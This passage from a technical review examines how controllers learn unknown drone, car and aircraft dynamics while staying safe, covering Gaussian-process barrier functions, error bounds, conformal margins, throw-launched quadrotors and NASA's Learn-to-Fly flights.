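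The second simulation used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Ten numbers describe its position, velocity and orientation, and the commands are the thrust and three turning rates. The controller was given the relation between position and velocity but not the effect of the commands. Thrust weakened near the ground, by about a quarter at a height of 10 cm. One barrier function was meant to keep the drone above the ground and the other to keep it within a sphere. The controller alternated between them when choosing exploratory commands. The filter became feasible after about two seconds, and the drone hovered for the rest of the 50-second run.

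The drone's thrust acceleration could reach 15,000 in either direction, roughly 1,500 times the 9.81 used for gravity. Since exploration favours commands at the limits of the permitted range, the drone's speed could change by up to 0.15 m/s in a single sampling interval of 0.00001 seconds. At a more ordinary 1,000 readings per second, it could change by up to 15 m/s between readings. Narrower thrust limits would probably have allowed slower sampling, but the paper does not report such a test.

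### Optimistic commands against random ones

The theorem shows that optimistic commands are sufficient for safety, but other commands might also keep the system safe. Capone and colleagues therefore compared their method with a version that drew its exploratory commands at random from the whole permitted range. They ran 100 simulations from different starting states within the safe set and repeated the comparison at several sampling rates, for both the car and the drone.

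Both methods sometimes failed at low sampling rates, when the controller received too little data before the margin ran out. Optimistic exploration failed less often than random exploration and, according to the 2023 preprint, needed fewer readings on average. Capone and colleagues attribute this to its aim of making the filter feasible, which random exploration lacks. Faster sampling also reduced the amount of data needed, because the machine had moved less by the time the updated model was ready.

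Random commands are a weak baseline, though. The information a reading gives about b grows with the square of the command, and for a command drawn uniformly between full braking and full throttle, that square averages a third of its value at either limit. Part of the optimistic commands' advantage could therefore come from their strength instead of their direction. A comparison with random choices between full braking and full throttle would have separated these effects.

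For the car, it would also have been useful to include a controller that braked whenever the filter failed. Designing this controller would require knowing only that braking slows the car.

### What the controller is given before it starts

Capone and colleagues describe their method as the first to learn safely using a control barrier function with a zero model, no prior measurements and no backup controller. In both simulations, however, the controller had ten data points at the start. It used them only to set the kernel's parameters, so the model's predictions still began at zero. But those parameters encode how large the unknown effects are likely to be and how quickly they vary with the state. On a real machine, someone would have to record the ten points before the guarantee applied.

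Capone and colleagues point to techniques that could reduce this dependence, including error bounds that allow for unknown parameters. Capone, Lederer and Hirche derived such bounds from data in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*. The theorem itself assumes a suitable kernel and known limits on how irregular the dynamics are. It also requires a bounded safe set, which h = z − 1.8v does not provide unless the designers also limit the gap and speed.

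The barrier function also encodes knowledge about the car. To show that h = z − 1.8v is valid with a surplus of ε, an engineer would normally use the fact that braking slows the car. An engineer who knows this already has a sensible emergency command, so the car is not a convincing example of a machine without a backup. The method makes more sense when the engineer knows that some command can keep the machine safe but not which one, for example after someone has connected a drone's motors in the wrong order.

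Capone and colleagues reply that the barrier function needs to be valid only in the part of the safe set that the machine visits. Designers could also start with a small region that is easy to control and expand it as data arrive, or require a command to satisfy several candidate barrier functions at once.

The sampling rate is a more immediate obstacle. An interval of 0.00001 seconds means 100,000 readings per second, a hundred times the rate of a robot controller running at 1,000 Hz. The interval is also 4,000 times shorter than the 40 ms that Dai and colleagues cite for a fast Gaussian process method on a laptop. The 2023 preprint acknowledges that the rate is high for many applications, but argues that the theoretical number of tests is conservative because a machine visits only part of its safe set, and that fewer may be enough in practice.

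That argument supports slower sampling but does not show how slow is safe. In the simulations, Capone and colleagues chose the sampling interval without calculating it from the theorem, so the safe runs do not confirm the theoretical rate. If hardware limits the rate, they recommend making the model update as fast as possible. They have not yet tried the method on a real machine.

The method also doesn't control how well the machine performs while exploring. A car that alternates between full throttle and full braking may stay within its safety limit and still be unacceptable to passengers. Capone and colleagues say that safety was their main concern, and that the controller could also collect data whenever its performance was unsatisfactory. They also suggest exploring before the filter becomes infeasible, which would increase the range of commands the filter allows.

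Exploring earlier would help considerably in the example. At any margin above 6.7 m, every command from full braking to full throttle passes the filter, even with the zero model, so the controller could test both extremes using only certified commands. Afterwards, the driver could keep the throttle fully open down to a margin of 3.4 m instead of 6.7 m. This would require the car to brake once on an open road, or more often if the effect of the brakes changed with speed.

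## Where error bounds come from before there are data

The Gaussian process controllers in the last three sections rely on an error bound, and someone has to choose its kernel and norm limit before the first measurement. If either choice is wrong, the safety theorem is still correct but does not apply to the machine.

Engineers usually set such constants by trial and error, but here the trial that reveals a bad constant may end in a collision. Other statistical models have the same problem. Schoellig and colleagues note that a model with a fixed list of terms and uncertain coefficients gives overconfident results if the list is wrong.

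### What a kernel and a norm limit assume

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x₂) = v · exp(−(x − x₂)² / (2ℓ²)),

where v is the variance before any readings and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the function's values stay similar. With x₂ fixed, the kernel is a bump about ℓ wide, centred on x₂. The kernel's function family consists of weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of these sums. If bump i has weight c_i and centre x_i, the norm of the sum is the square root of Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j), taken over all pairs of bumps. A function that changes sharply within a distance much shorter than ℓ needs large bumps of opposite sign that almost cancel, which gives it a large norm.

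A designer who assumes that the norm is at most B therefore limits how much the function can differ between two points:

|f(x) − f(x₂)| ≤ B · √(2v − 2k(x, x₂)).

Suppose f is the error in the modelled brake effect at each speed, in m/s per kilonewton, with v = 0.16 and B = 2. Between 19 and 24 m/s, f can change by up to 0.71 if the length scale is 5 m/s, but by only 0.20 if it is 20 m/s. Choosing a length scale therefore implicitly makes a claim about the brakes.

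The limit B also appears directly in β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss several versions of the error bound. When the noise variance s² is below 1, one of them sets

β = B + (R/s) · √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise and K is the matrix of kernel values, as before. The controller can calculate the second term as it collects readings. The first term has to come from the designer, and no amount of data makes it smaller. With exact readings, β is simply B.

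### Two readings that fit both kernels

Suppose the car's brakes weaken at high speed. Their true effect is 1.2 m/s per kilonewton at 14 and 19 m/s, but only 0.8 at 24 m/s. The nominal model predicts 1.2 at every speed. The controller has exact readings at 14 and 19 m/s, is given the drift, and uses β = 2. It must then brake at 24 m/s with a gap of 50 m, where the safety condition lets the margin shrink by at most 3.4 m/s.

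| Length scale | Predicted range of the brake effect at 24 m/s | Least force that passes | Actual change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.61 to 1.79 | 10.8 kN | −1.3 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 1.13 to 1.27 | 5.8 kN | −5.3 m/s |

With the longer length scale, the filter outputs a force that breaks the safety condition, and the predicted range does not reveal the problem. The shorter length scale keeps the car safe but makes it brake very hard.

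The two readings cannot show which kernel is right, because both models reproduce them exactly. The usual way to choose a length scale is to maximise the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the readings. This method would favour the dangerous 20 m/s kernel, whose likelihood is 3.2 times that of the 5 m/s kernel because a smoother function is more likely to produce two equal readings.

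The weakening of the brakes requires a norm of at least 1.35 with the shorter length scale and at least 11.9 with the longer one, so a limit of 2 is too low for the longer one. A reading at 24 m/s would have revealed this. But no set of readings can confirm that a limit is high enough, because the function could still change sharply between the measured points.

### How often the usual shortcuts fail

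The theoretical values of β are often so large that a controller using them could hardly move the system. Many researchers therefore use a fixed number instead, and Fiedler and colleagues list published methods with β set to 2, 3 or 4. To test β = 2, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. The model had the correct kernel, but on average the function left the predicted range at one or more points in 27% of the datasets.

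The failure rate varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. That is close to the largest spread possible with this average, so the shortcut must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. Success with β = 2 on one machine is therefore little evidence that it will work on the next. The test was demanding, though, because all the readings came from one quarter of the interval on which the bound had to hold.

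Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only settings it predicts to be safe. They used one function and 10,000 runs for each choice of β:

| How β was set | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with the true norm | 0 |
| From the formula, with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the theory allows about 100 unsafe runs. The formula worked when given the right norm, but someone tuning a real machine would not know that norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no practical way to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound on it. Numerical methods generally give lower bounds. Tokmak and colleagues used such methods in 2023 to make heuristic estimates without a guarantee. Choosing a huge upper bound to be safe can leave the algorithm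 with no new settings to try, and it is unclear what would count as huge.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) presents these findings to control engineers, who often tune controllers while the machine is running. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), which develops one such method, also acknowledges that its safety statement depends in practice on the choice of kernel, the calibration of its parameters and whether the norm and noise assumptions hold.

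### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps trials safe using a limit L on the function's slope, also called a Lipschitz constant, and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a reading y at one setting, the value at a distance d from that setting must be at least y − E − L·d. The algorithm tries only settings for which this number is above the safety threshold, so every trial is certain to be safe if L and E are right. It uses a Gaussian process only to choose among the safe settings, so a bad kernel can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe.

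For the car, the designer would have to say how much the brake effect can change per m/s of speed. The true figure between 19 and 24 m/s is 0.08. If the designer assumed 0.05, the algorithm's lower limit at 24 m/s would be 0.95, which is still too high. A slope limit can therefore be wrong too, but a brake engineer can check it against what is known about heat and friction. Estimating it from data would again require trials, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that those trials would already have to be safe.

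### Allowing for several length scales

Capone and colleagues, who study unknown kernel parameters, keep the Gaussian process but do not fix the length scale at a single value. They start with a probability distribution over the possible length scales, update it with the readings, and find a range that contains the true length scale with a chosen probability. The error bound uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale in that range, multiplied by a larger β.

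In the car example, suppose this range runs from 5 to 20 m/s. The theorem then doubles β from 2 to 4, and the error allowance at 24 m/s becomes 1.18, almost as large as the predicted brake effect of 1.2. The filter would command nearly 400 kN of braking. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical factor is very large. In their experiments, they set it to 2 for every method, so they tested the choice of standard deviation but not the full guarantee.

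That choice helped considerably. On data from a Sarcos robot arm, with 850 training points, 98% of the test measurements fell outside the standard method's range and 8% fell outside theirs. With 10,000 points, the figures were 97% and 1%. On Boston house prices, the figures were 41% and 19% with 50 training points, and 48% and 35% with 450. Some of these failures may reflect measurement noise, because the test compared noisy measurements with a range meant for the underlying function.

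They also simulated a one-link robot arm with only ten training points. Their controller kept the tracking error within the specified limit, while controllers based on the standard method and on averaging over many length scales did not. But when a controller starts without data, the range of length scales comes entirely from the initial distribution, so the designer still has to specify which length scales are plausible, even without having to choose a single one.

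### Bounds from the current trajectory

A machine can also change so suddenly, for example after an unexpected failure, that old data become misleading. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) presents a controller for such cases that uses only data from the current trajectory. The machine's velocity changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where both f and g are unknown.

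The method has two layers. In the first, the controller calculates intervals that must contain f and g. It needs slope limits for both functions, exact measurements of the state and its rate of change, and a starting interval wide enough to contain the true values.

Suppose a drone has just damaged a propeller. Its vertical acceleration is f + g·u, where u is the command. The true values are f = −10 and g = 4, but the controller has only the bounds that both lie between −20 and 20. The command u = 1 produces an acceleration of −6, so f + g = −6 and neither f nor g can exceed 14. The command u = 3 then produces an acceleration of 2, so f + 3g = 2. Since f lies between −20 and 14, g must lie between −4 and 7.3.

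The controller now uses this narrower interval for g with the first reading to bound f between −13.3 and −2. It then uses the second reading to bound g between 1.3 and 5.1. Each further pass cuts the interval for g to a third of its width. If the drone has moved between readings, the controller widens each interval by the slope limit times the distance, so some uncertainty remains. As with the throttle log, two readings at the same command could not have separated f from g.

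The second layer keeps the machine inside the safe set with a reciprocal barrier, such as 1/h, which is small when the margin h is large and grows without limit as h approaches zero. Near the boundary, the controller computes a target velocity that points back into the safe set. With 1/h, the slope of the barrier quadruples when the margin halves, so the target velocity rises steeply. Another reciprocal barrier generates the command that keeps the actual velocity close to the target.

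This correction can grow without limit, so it eventually outweighs any finite drift, and the command depends on an estimate of g but not of f. The safety theorem requires the error in the estimate of g to be small compared with the estimated effect of the command. With a single command, the estimate must at least have the right sign. The first estimate is random because there are no data, so the controller needs enough informative readings before the machine gets close to the boundary, but it issues no test commands to obtain them. Verginis and colleagues show that more frequent readings limit how much the error can grow between updates.

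In some states, the estimated command may have almost no influence on the barrier. The controller then switches to a new barrier function that the command does influence, but that has a smaller safe set. Under a geometric assumption, a machine with n position coordinates needs at most 2n + 1 such functions between two readings.

Verginis and colleagues also prove that some machines can be kept safe without data. If there are as many commands as position coordinates, and a push in any direction always produces some acceleration in that direction, a reciprocal barrier can keep the machine safe by pushing it inwards. The controller needs only the direction of a command's effect, not its strength. For a car, it would be enough to know that braking slows it down, but the theorems set no limit on the commands, so the brakes would have to deliver whatever force the barrier required.

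### A drone inside a circle

Verginis and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated two-rotor drone that moved in a vertical plane and had to stay inside a circle of radius 0.6. The controller took a reading every 0.1 seconds, and the drone stayed inside the circle for the whole 8.5-second run. The controller had to switch to a second barrier function several times but never needed a third.

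The theorem's condition on the error in g did not always hold during the run, so the theorem did not cover the run. Verginis and colleagues conclude that the condition is not necessary for safety. The run is one successful example and does not confirm the guarantee.

The test was also fairly mild. The drone's intended path reached only about 0.62 from the centre, and a controller already designed for the drone supplied the desired commands. No part failed during the run, although sudden failures had motivated the method. After a real failure, the controller would have to discard its earlier readings, since they could conflict with new ones. The slope limits would also have to hold for the damaged drone.

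### Margins from recent errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's recent errors to set a margin that holds with a stated probability, so a controller can avoid assumptions about the size of the model error. Suppose a model's last nine errors, in m/s², were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and that the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. Then the next error is at most 0.3, the sixth smallest of the nine, with a probability of at least 60%, and at most 0.6 with a probability of at least 90%. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works or why it makes errors.

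Conformal prediction requires the next error to resemble the earlier ones. A drone that flies from still air into a strong wind violates this requirement. Weighted conformal prediction reduces the problem by giving recent errors more weight, but its error bound can grow only after larger errors have occurred.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a safety filter for a small drone. The controller starts with a nominal model of the drone, including the effect of commands, and learns an extra term d(x) for disturbances such as wind. Since d does not depend on the command, ordinary flight data are enough to learn it. For the same reason, d cannot generally represent changes in the effect of thrust, such as those caused by a heavy load.

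A small neural network relearns d about twice a second, the controller updates the conformal margin ten times a second, and the filter chooses a command 100 times a second. After each network update, the controller discards the old network's errors and starts collecting new ones. It calculates the margin only from flight data that the current network has not trained on.

The conformal formula gives an infinite margin when there are too few errors. With equal weights and a 90% target, for example, a finite margin requires at least nine errors. Pan and colleagues instead start the margin at zero, so the filter makes no allowance for error when the model is least reliable. In simulation, the margin covered the true disturbance less often than intended during the first ten seconds or so.

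### What a 60% margin promises

In the simulations, Pan and colleagues set the target probability to 60% because a higher value made the drone too cautious at the start. They describe the result as a safety guarantee with that probability, but the 60% applies to each instant separately, not to the flight as a whole.

The simulated flights were much safer than this suggests. The robot had to follow a circle that lay entirely inside an obstacle, so the filter had to keep pushing it outwards. Over ten trials with each of three disturbances, the robot never hit the obstacle when it used the online version, although the margin covered the true disturbance only 59% to 67% of the time. An error larger than the margin causes a collision only if it points towards the obstacle while the robot is very close. Even with a carefully tuned adaptive filter, which assumed a fixed form for the disturbance,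 the robot spent 42.5% of the time inside the obstacle when the disturbance varied over time.

In these simulations, Pan and colleagues estimated the disturbance from differences between successive measurements, an approximation without a strict guarantee. They also derive a margin that avoids this approximation but requires slope limits for the disturbance, the learned model and the trajectory. Under one disturbance, this margin kept the robot an average of 1.1 m from the obstacle, compared with 0.16 m for the approximate margin. The proof uses predictions over one second, but the algorithm measures errors over a single 0.01-second step, so the theorem may not cover the algorithm as they ran it.

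### A 38-gram drone in the wind

Pan and colleagues also flew a real 38 g drone in a figure of eight around two obstacles, with three fans producing a wind of 7.6 m/s. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. They raised the target to 90% and flew each controller five times:

| Controller | Time too close to an obstacle | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
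| Robust filter without learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive filters with a fixed form for the wind | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning after 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning after 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained on one 150-second flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained on two such flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The learned model let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did and was far safer than the adaptive filters. But the drone broke the limit at times with every version of Neural Barriers, and it did so least with the robust filter. At its closest, the drone was on average about 12 cm inside the limit when learning began after 500 samples, and about half a centimetre inside when it began after 2,400.

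The difference shows the value of a warm start. At 120 samples a second, 500 samples take about four seconds and 2,400 take 20 seconds. With the longer wait, the network trained on more of the windy course before it influenced the filter, and the early flight was steadier. More data did not always help. Violations increased after the second pre-training flight, which also brought the drone closer to the obstacles and left less room for error. With only five flights per controller, some of these differences may be chance.

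Even with a warm start, the drone has to fly for the first 20 seconds with its nominal model and whatever margin it has, so the method still depends on that model being good enough to keep it in the air.

### Choosing which assumption to trust

Some safety violations may be acceptable if the machine can survive them. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a tuning method that makes no assumptions about the safety function but lets the user choose how often unsafe trials may occur, as long as that rate is above zero. The method could suit a light drone flying among foam obstacles, but not a car approaching another vehicle.

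| Source of the bound | Needed in advance | What it promises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and norm limit | Kernel, norm limit and noise limit | A bound at all states and times, with a chosen probability | The function is rougher than assumed, and the bound is too narrow |
| Range of length scales (Capone and colleagues) | Type of kernel and a distribution over its parameters | A bound that covers every length scale in the range | The distribution is wrong, or the bound is too wide to use |
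| Slope limits and current trajectory (Verginis and colleagues) | Slope limits, starting intervals and exact measurements | Certain bounds on the dynamics, and safety if the estimate of g is accurate enough | Informative readings arrive too late, or the actuators are too weak |
| Recent errors (Pan and colleagues) | Nominal model with the correct input effect | A chosen coverage at each instant, if new errors resemble recent ones | Conditions change too quickly, or there are too few errors |

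Before the first reading, only prior assumptions can supply a bound, and slope limits are probably the easiest for an engineer to judge. Once readings arrive, recent errors can help check the other bounds. If errors repeatedly exceed a bound that should hold with 99% probability, the kernel or one of the limits must be wrong, and the controller can become more cautious. However, this check covers only commands the machine has used, so data from a coasting car cannot be used to check the error bound for its brakes.

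## Drones and aircraft that identify themselves in flight

The drone in Pan and colleagues' wind tests started with a model of how its rotors respond to commands. Three other projects have flown real aircraft whose controllers had to learn in the air how the aircraft responds. Researchers at Delft University of Technology launch a quadrotor whose controller measures the effect of each motor before the drone can hit the ground. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project builds an aerodynamic model of an aeroplane during flight. RAPTOR, a neural network trained in simulation, adapts to real quadrotors it was not trained on. None of the three uses a barrier function or an error bound, so the evidence for their safety comes from flights rather than proofs.

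### How much time a throw allows

*Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (Blaha, Smeur and Remes, 2024) describes a controller that starts with little information about the drone. It is told that the drone has four rotors pointing upwards, and it is given the position and orientation of the inertial measurement unit, the sensor package that measures rotation and acceleration. It is not told how strong the motors are, how fast they respond or which way each one tilts the drone.

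If we ignore air resistance and thrust, a drone thrown from ground level to a height of 3.5 m rises for √(2 × 3.5/9.81) = 0.84 s and falls for the same time, so the whole throw lasts 1.69 s. In the experiments, the motors spin down for 250 ms, and the tests then take 450 ms. If the spin-down begins at release, the tests end after 0.70 s, with the drone at 3.4 m and still rising slightly. That leaves 0.99 s before impact.

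The drone can't use all of that time, because it has to turn upright and then stop its fall. The height this takes depends on its thrust-to-weight ratio. At a ratio of 2, full thrust slows the fall as quickly as gravity sped it up, so the drone must be upright at full thrust by halfway down. This gives it 0.74 s after the tests. At a ratio of 1.2, stopping takes five times the distance the drone has already fallen, and the time shrinks to 0.49 s. The controller learns this ratio only from the tests.

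### Testing four motors without losing the gyroscope

The controller tests one motor at a time, commanding two sudden steps and then a decreasing ramp. The steps make the rotor accelerate as sharply as possible, and the ramp covers many levels of thrust. Feedback control stays off until all four tests are complete.

These tests must be strong enough for the drone's response to stand out from sensor noise, but gentle enough that the drone doesn't spin too fast to measure. Less than 100 ms of extreme motor command can spin a small drone faster than 2,000° per second, the most that a typical gyroscope can measure. The controller would then lose its estimate of which way is up and could not recover.

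At the start of each motor's test, the controller therefore records the rotation rate and divides the remaining margin below the limit by the number of motors still to test. If the motor uses up its share, the controller cuts the command. For example, if the drone is already rolling at 400° per second, the margin is 1,600 and the first motor's share is 400, so the controller cuts that motor's command at 800° per second. The rotor keeps pushing while it slows down, which may add as much as another 400. If the second motor pushes the same way, its share is a third of the remaining 800, and the rate stays below 1,740. The other two motors must then push the drone back, because a quadrotor that can hover needs rotors that oppose each other.

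Only two motors push in any one direction, so dividing the margin by two might seem enough. In the example, however, the first motor's share would be 800, and the spin-down could carry the drone all the way to the limit. (The paper defines the divisor as the number of motors left after the current one, which would be zero for the last motor. The example counts the current motor as well.)

This rule works like a safety filter that needs no model, because the gyroscope measures the limited quantity directly. But it assumes that a rotor slows down as quickly as it speeds up. In one launch, the controller cut short the tests of the first two motors to protect the roll measurement.

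### Updating 52 numbers with every reading

The controller fits 13 numbers for each motor. Three describe how changes in the motor's thrust push the drone along each axis, and three describe how those changes rotate it. Another three describe the rotation the drone picks up when the rotor speeds up or slows down. The last four are the motor's top speed, its idle speed, its response time and the shape of the curve that relates commands to speed.

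It uses recursive least squares, a method that updates a fitted model after each reading without storing the earlier ones. The model predicts a reading y as xᵀθ, where x holds known quantities, such as measured changes in rotor speed, and θ holds the unknown numbers. A matrix P records how uncertain θ still is. Each reading triggers four calculations:

e = y − xᵀθ,

K = Px / (λ + xᵀPx),

θ ← θ + Ke,

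P ← (P − KxᵀP)/λ.

The first is the prediction error, and K determines how far the error moves the estimate. With λ = 1, this is the regression used for the throttle log in the second section, carried out one reading at a time. A λ below 1 gradually discounts old readings. Blaha and colleagues take 2,000 readings a second and choose λ = exp(−0.0005/0.2) = 0.9975, so a reading loses 63% of its weight in 0.2 s. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, which would give old readings more weight than new ones.)

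With a single unknown, θ starts at 0 and P at 100. If x = 1 and the first reading is y = 1, then K = 0.99, θ rises to 0.99 and P drops to 0.99. For the second reading, K is 0.5. If x = 0, K is zero and the estimate doesn't move, while P keeps growing because each update divides it by λ. This happens to a motor that is waiting at idle speed for its test. In the recorded flights, the estimates for such motors were meaningless until the test began and then settled almost at once.

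Discounting old readings may make some estimates less accurate. In simulations, the typical error in a motor's top speed was 8% for the first motor tested but 1% for the last, probably because the first motor's readings were the oldest when the tests ended.

### From tumbling to a fixed position

At the end of the 450 ms, the controller switches to the fitted numbers and turns on feedback. The innermost loop uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which adjusts the current command instead of calculating a new one from a complete model. If the drone's measured angular acceleration is 10 rad/s², the target is −20, and each unit of command adds 60, the controller reduces the command by half a unit. A short test can be enough because the measured acceleration already includes the drift, so the controller needs only the input effect and the motor response.

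A second loop compares the drone's orientation with its target orientation and commands angular accelerations to correct the difference. A third loop calculates the orientation and thrust needed to bring the drone to a set position. The controller calculates the gains of these loops from the measured response time of the motors, using damping ratios that the engineers chose beforehand. An external camera system measures the drone's position, but it is not used for the identification.

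Blaha and colleagues made 57 controlled launches to heights of 3.5 to 4 m, and the drone stabilised its attitude every time. Suitable logs exist only for the last 20. To make the launches repeatable, a conventional controller with parameters from bench tests flew the drone upwards, instead of a person throwing it. The controller gave the drone a random rotation of up to 10 rad/s (about 570° per second) before the motors spun down. After the hand-over, the drone's rotation rate differed from the requested rate by more than 20 rad/s at first, but the inner loop was following the request within 200 ms.

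They also simulated 1,000 throws of about 4 m with lopsided quadrotors. The distance of each rotor from the centre of gravity varied from 5 to 15 cm, its direction by up to 30° either way, and its response time from 15 to 35 ms. The controller stabilised all 1,000. Most fitted parameters had typical errors below about 10%, but the error in the shape of the motor curve was 20% or more. The simulation replaced any drone that was physically unable to hover, so the result assumes that some command can save the drone.

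### When the sensor's position is unknown too

When a drone rotates, its accelerometer measures more than the acceleration of the drone's centre of gravity. At 400° per second, a sensor 2 cm from the axis of rotation registers an extra 1 m/s². The first method can correct for this because it is given the sensor's position. The method in *Flying a Quadrotor with Unknown Actuators and Sensor Configuration* (Blaha, Smeur and colleagues, 2024) is not given the sensor's position or orientation, or the direction of each rotor's thrust.

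A person first throws the drone about 1 m into the air with some spin and catches it, then repeats this with the spin around a different axis. While it tumbles freely, the accelerometer measures only the effect of its own position r:

a = Ω' × r + Ω × (Ω × r).

Here Ω is the rotation rate, Ω' is its rate of change and × is the vector cross product. The equation is linear in r, so least squares can solve it. One throw is generally not enough, because a drone spinning steadily around one axis gives no information about how far along that axis the sensor lies. Two throws located the sensor to within a millimetre, and a third hardly helped.

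On the third flight, a launch to 3.5 m, the controller tests the motors as before. It then calculates the direction in which they can push without rotating the drone, and treats this direction as up. To test the method, Blaha and colleagues rotated the sensor's measurements in software by −15°, 24° and −64°. The controller estimated these angles as −14.1°, 23.7° and −61.0°, accurately enough to control the drone's position. In simulation, the method also worked for a drone with six tilted rotors that can hover in several orientations.

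For the real drone, the researchers calculated the sensor's position from logs on the ground and entered it by hand, although they say the drone could do this calculation itself. The method also needs an external measurement of heading. Its first two experiments are low-risk because the motors do no work and a person catches the drone.

### Replacing the wind tunnel

An aeroplane is harder to identify than a quadrotor because the effect of each control surface changes with speed and with the angle of the oncoming air. Engineers usually measure these effects in a wind tunnel or compute them, build a simulator from the results and then design the controller. Morelli's *Real-Time Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling for Learn-To-Fly* describes NASA's plan to do the modelling, guidance and control design in flight instead. The time this could save grows with the number of control surfaces. Eugene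 Heim, one of the project's leaders, told Aerospace America that, by his calculation, conventional testing of one experimental aircraft with nine control surfaces and ten motors would take 45 billion years.

The project began with piloted flights of an Impala, a two-seat jet, which Brandon and Morelli report in *Real-Time Onboard Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling from Flight Data*. The pilot moved the stick and pedals in deliberately irregular ways while a display showed which combinations of angles and control positions the data already covered. A model for a large part of the jet's operating range was ready before the jet landed. Brandon (2014), in *Learn-To-Fly Project Overview*, describes lights in the rear cockpit that turned green or red depending on how well the model fitted.

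In later flights, a remote pilot slowly varied the speed and nose angle of a propeller-driven drone called the Bat-4 while a program moved its control surfaces. The new model did not control the aircraft in either series of flights; that step came in 2018.

### Test signals and a compact memory

For the 2018 flights, the engineers prepared programmed test inputs, which were small movements added to the controller's commands. Each control surface received its own mixture of sine waves. The mixtures were orthogonal, meaning the product of any two averages zero over a full cycle, so the engineers could move all the surfaces at once and still separate their effects.

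For example, suppose the ailerons move at 2 Hz and the rudder at 1 Hz, both with an amplitude of 1, and the rolling moment is three times the aileron signal minus twice the rudder signal. Multiplying the measured moment by the aileron signal and averaging over one second removes the rudder's contribution and leaves 3 × ½ = 1.5 from the ailerons. Doubling this gives the ailerons' correct effect, 3.

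Blaha and colleagues also considered such sine-wave signals and acknowledge that these need less data. They chose separate steps because they saw no easy way to guarantee that sine waves would be both safe and strong enough on a drone of unknown power.

*Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, describes how the onboard computer models each aerodynamic force and moment as a sum of terms, such as the angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) or the product of a rotation rate and a surface deflection. The engineers supplied a list of candidate terms, 25 for the rolling moment of one aircraft. The computer uses statistical tests to choose which terms to keep.

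The computer compresses all its past data into a small triangular matrix, so it does not need to keep the old readings. For a model with a single term, the matrix reduces to two numbers, r = √(Σx²) and q = Σxy/r, and the least-squares estimate is q/r. The computer updated the matrix with new data 50 times a second and recalculated the model five times a second. Unlike the Delft method, this one never discounts old data. The model therefore still reflects how the aircraft behaved at speeds it flew earlier, but after sudden damage the old data would probably slow the model's adjustment.

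The control laws used the model to decide how far to move each surface. Modelling and control conflict because a good controller suppresses disturbances, including the test signals used to build the model. In simulations of a glider, each worked well alone, but together they made the surfaces buzz, and some estimated effects were wrong by 30% to 50%. Changing the list of candidate terms, for instance by removing the cube of the angle of attack, solved the problem. The aircraft could choose among the terms, but its success depended on engineers having listed the right ones.

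### Ten test flights and their outcomes

According to *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations*, the fleet consisted of a modified commercial model aeroplane and four gliders, two of them with an unconventional shape. Snyder and colleagues cover the powered model, E1, and the unconventional glider, Woodstock. Thirteen flights took place over about two and a half weeks at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia, and the paper describes ten of them. A remote pilot handled E1's take-offs and landings and could take control at any time.

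| Flight | Setup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| E1, flight 2 | Model built first, then control by dynamic inversion | Followed its waypoints, with a small sideways error |
| E1, flight 3 | As flight 2, with an added correction for disturbances | Followed its waypoints, even when engaged near a stall |
| E1, flight 4 | Simpler controller with more preset gains | Stable after one hand-over; unstable roll oscillation after another, so the pilot took over |
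| E1, flight 5 | Short modelling phase, then modelling and control together | No harmful interaction |
| E1, flight 6 | As flight 5, with the memory cleared before each learning period | No harmful interaction |
| E1, flight 9 | Pitch made unstable | Stabilised and flew to its waypoint, twice |
| E1, flight 10 | Natural stability in roll removed | Stabilised after a few oscillations, twice |
| E1, flight 11 | Pitch made more unstable | Stabilised after a couple of oscillations, twice |
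| Woodstock, flight 1 | Drop from a balloon | Tail struck the support; spiralled to the ground |
| Woodstock, flight 2 | Drop from a balloon | Stalled and never regained control |

The failure in flight 4 occurred because the modelling program stopped at the hand-over, when E1 was flying at half its target speed. At half speed, the air pressure on the control surfaces is only a quarter as high, so the controller had calculated large gains. The automatic throttle then brought the aircraft up to full speed, but the gains stayed the same. The roll-rate gain was 0.5, compared with 0.06 after the successful hand-over. The stored model contained enough information to rescale the gains, but the controller did not use it.

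For the unstable flights, a hidden feedback loop moved one of E1's surfaces so that a small rise of the nose made it rise further. E1 began with a model of a stable aircraft, so its controller used the wrong sign for this effect for the first few seconds. The test signals and the large initial swings revealed the instability, and the controller adjusted its gains.

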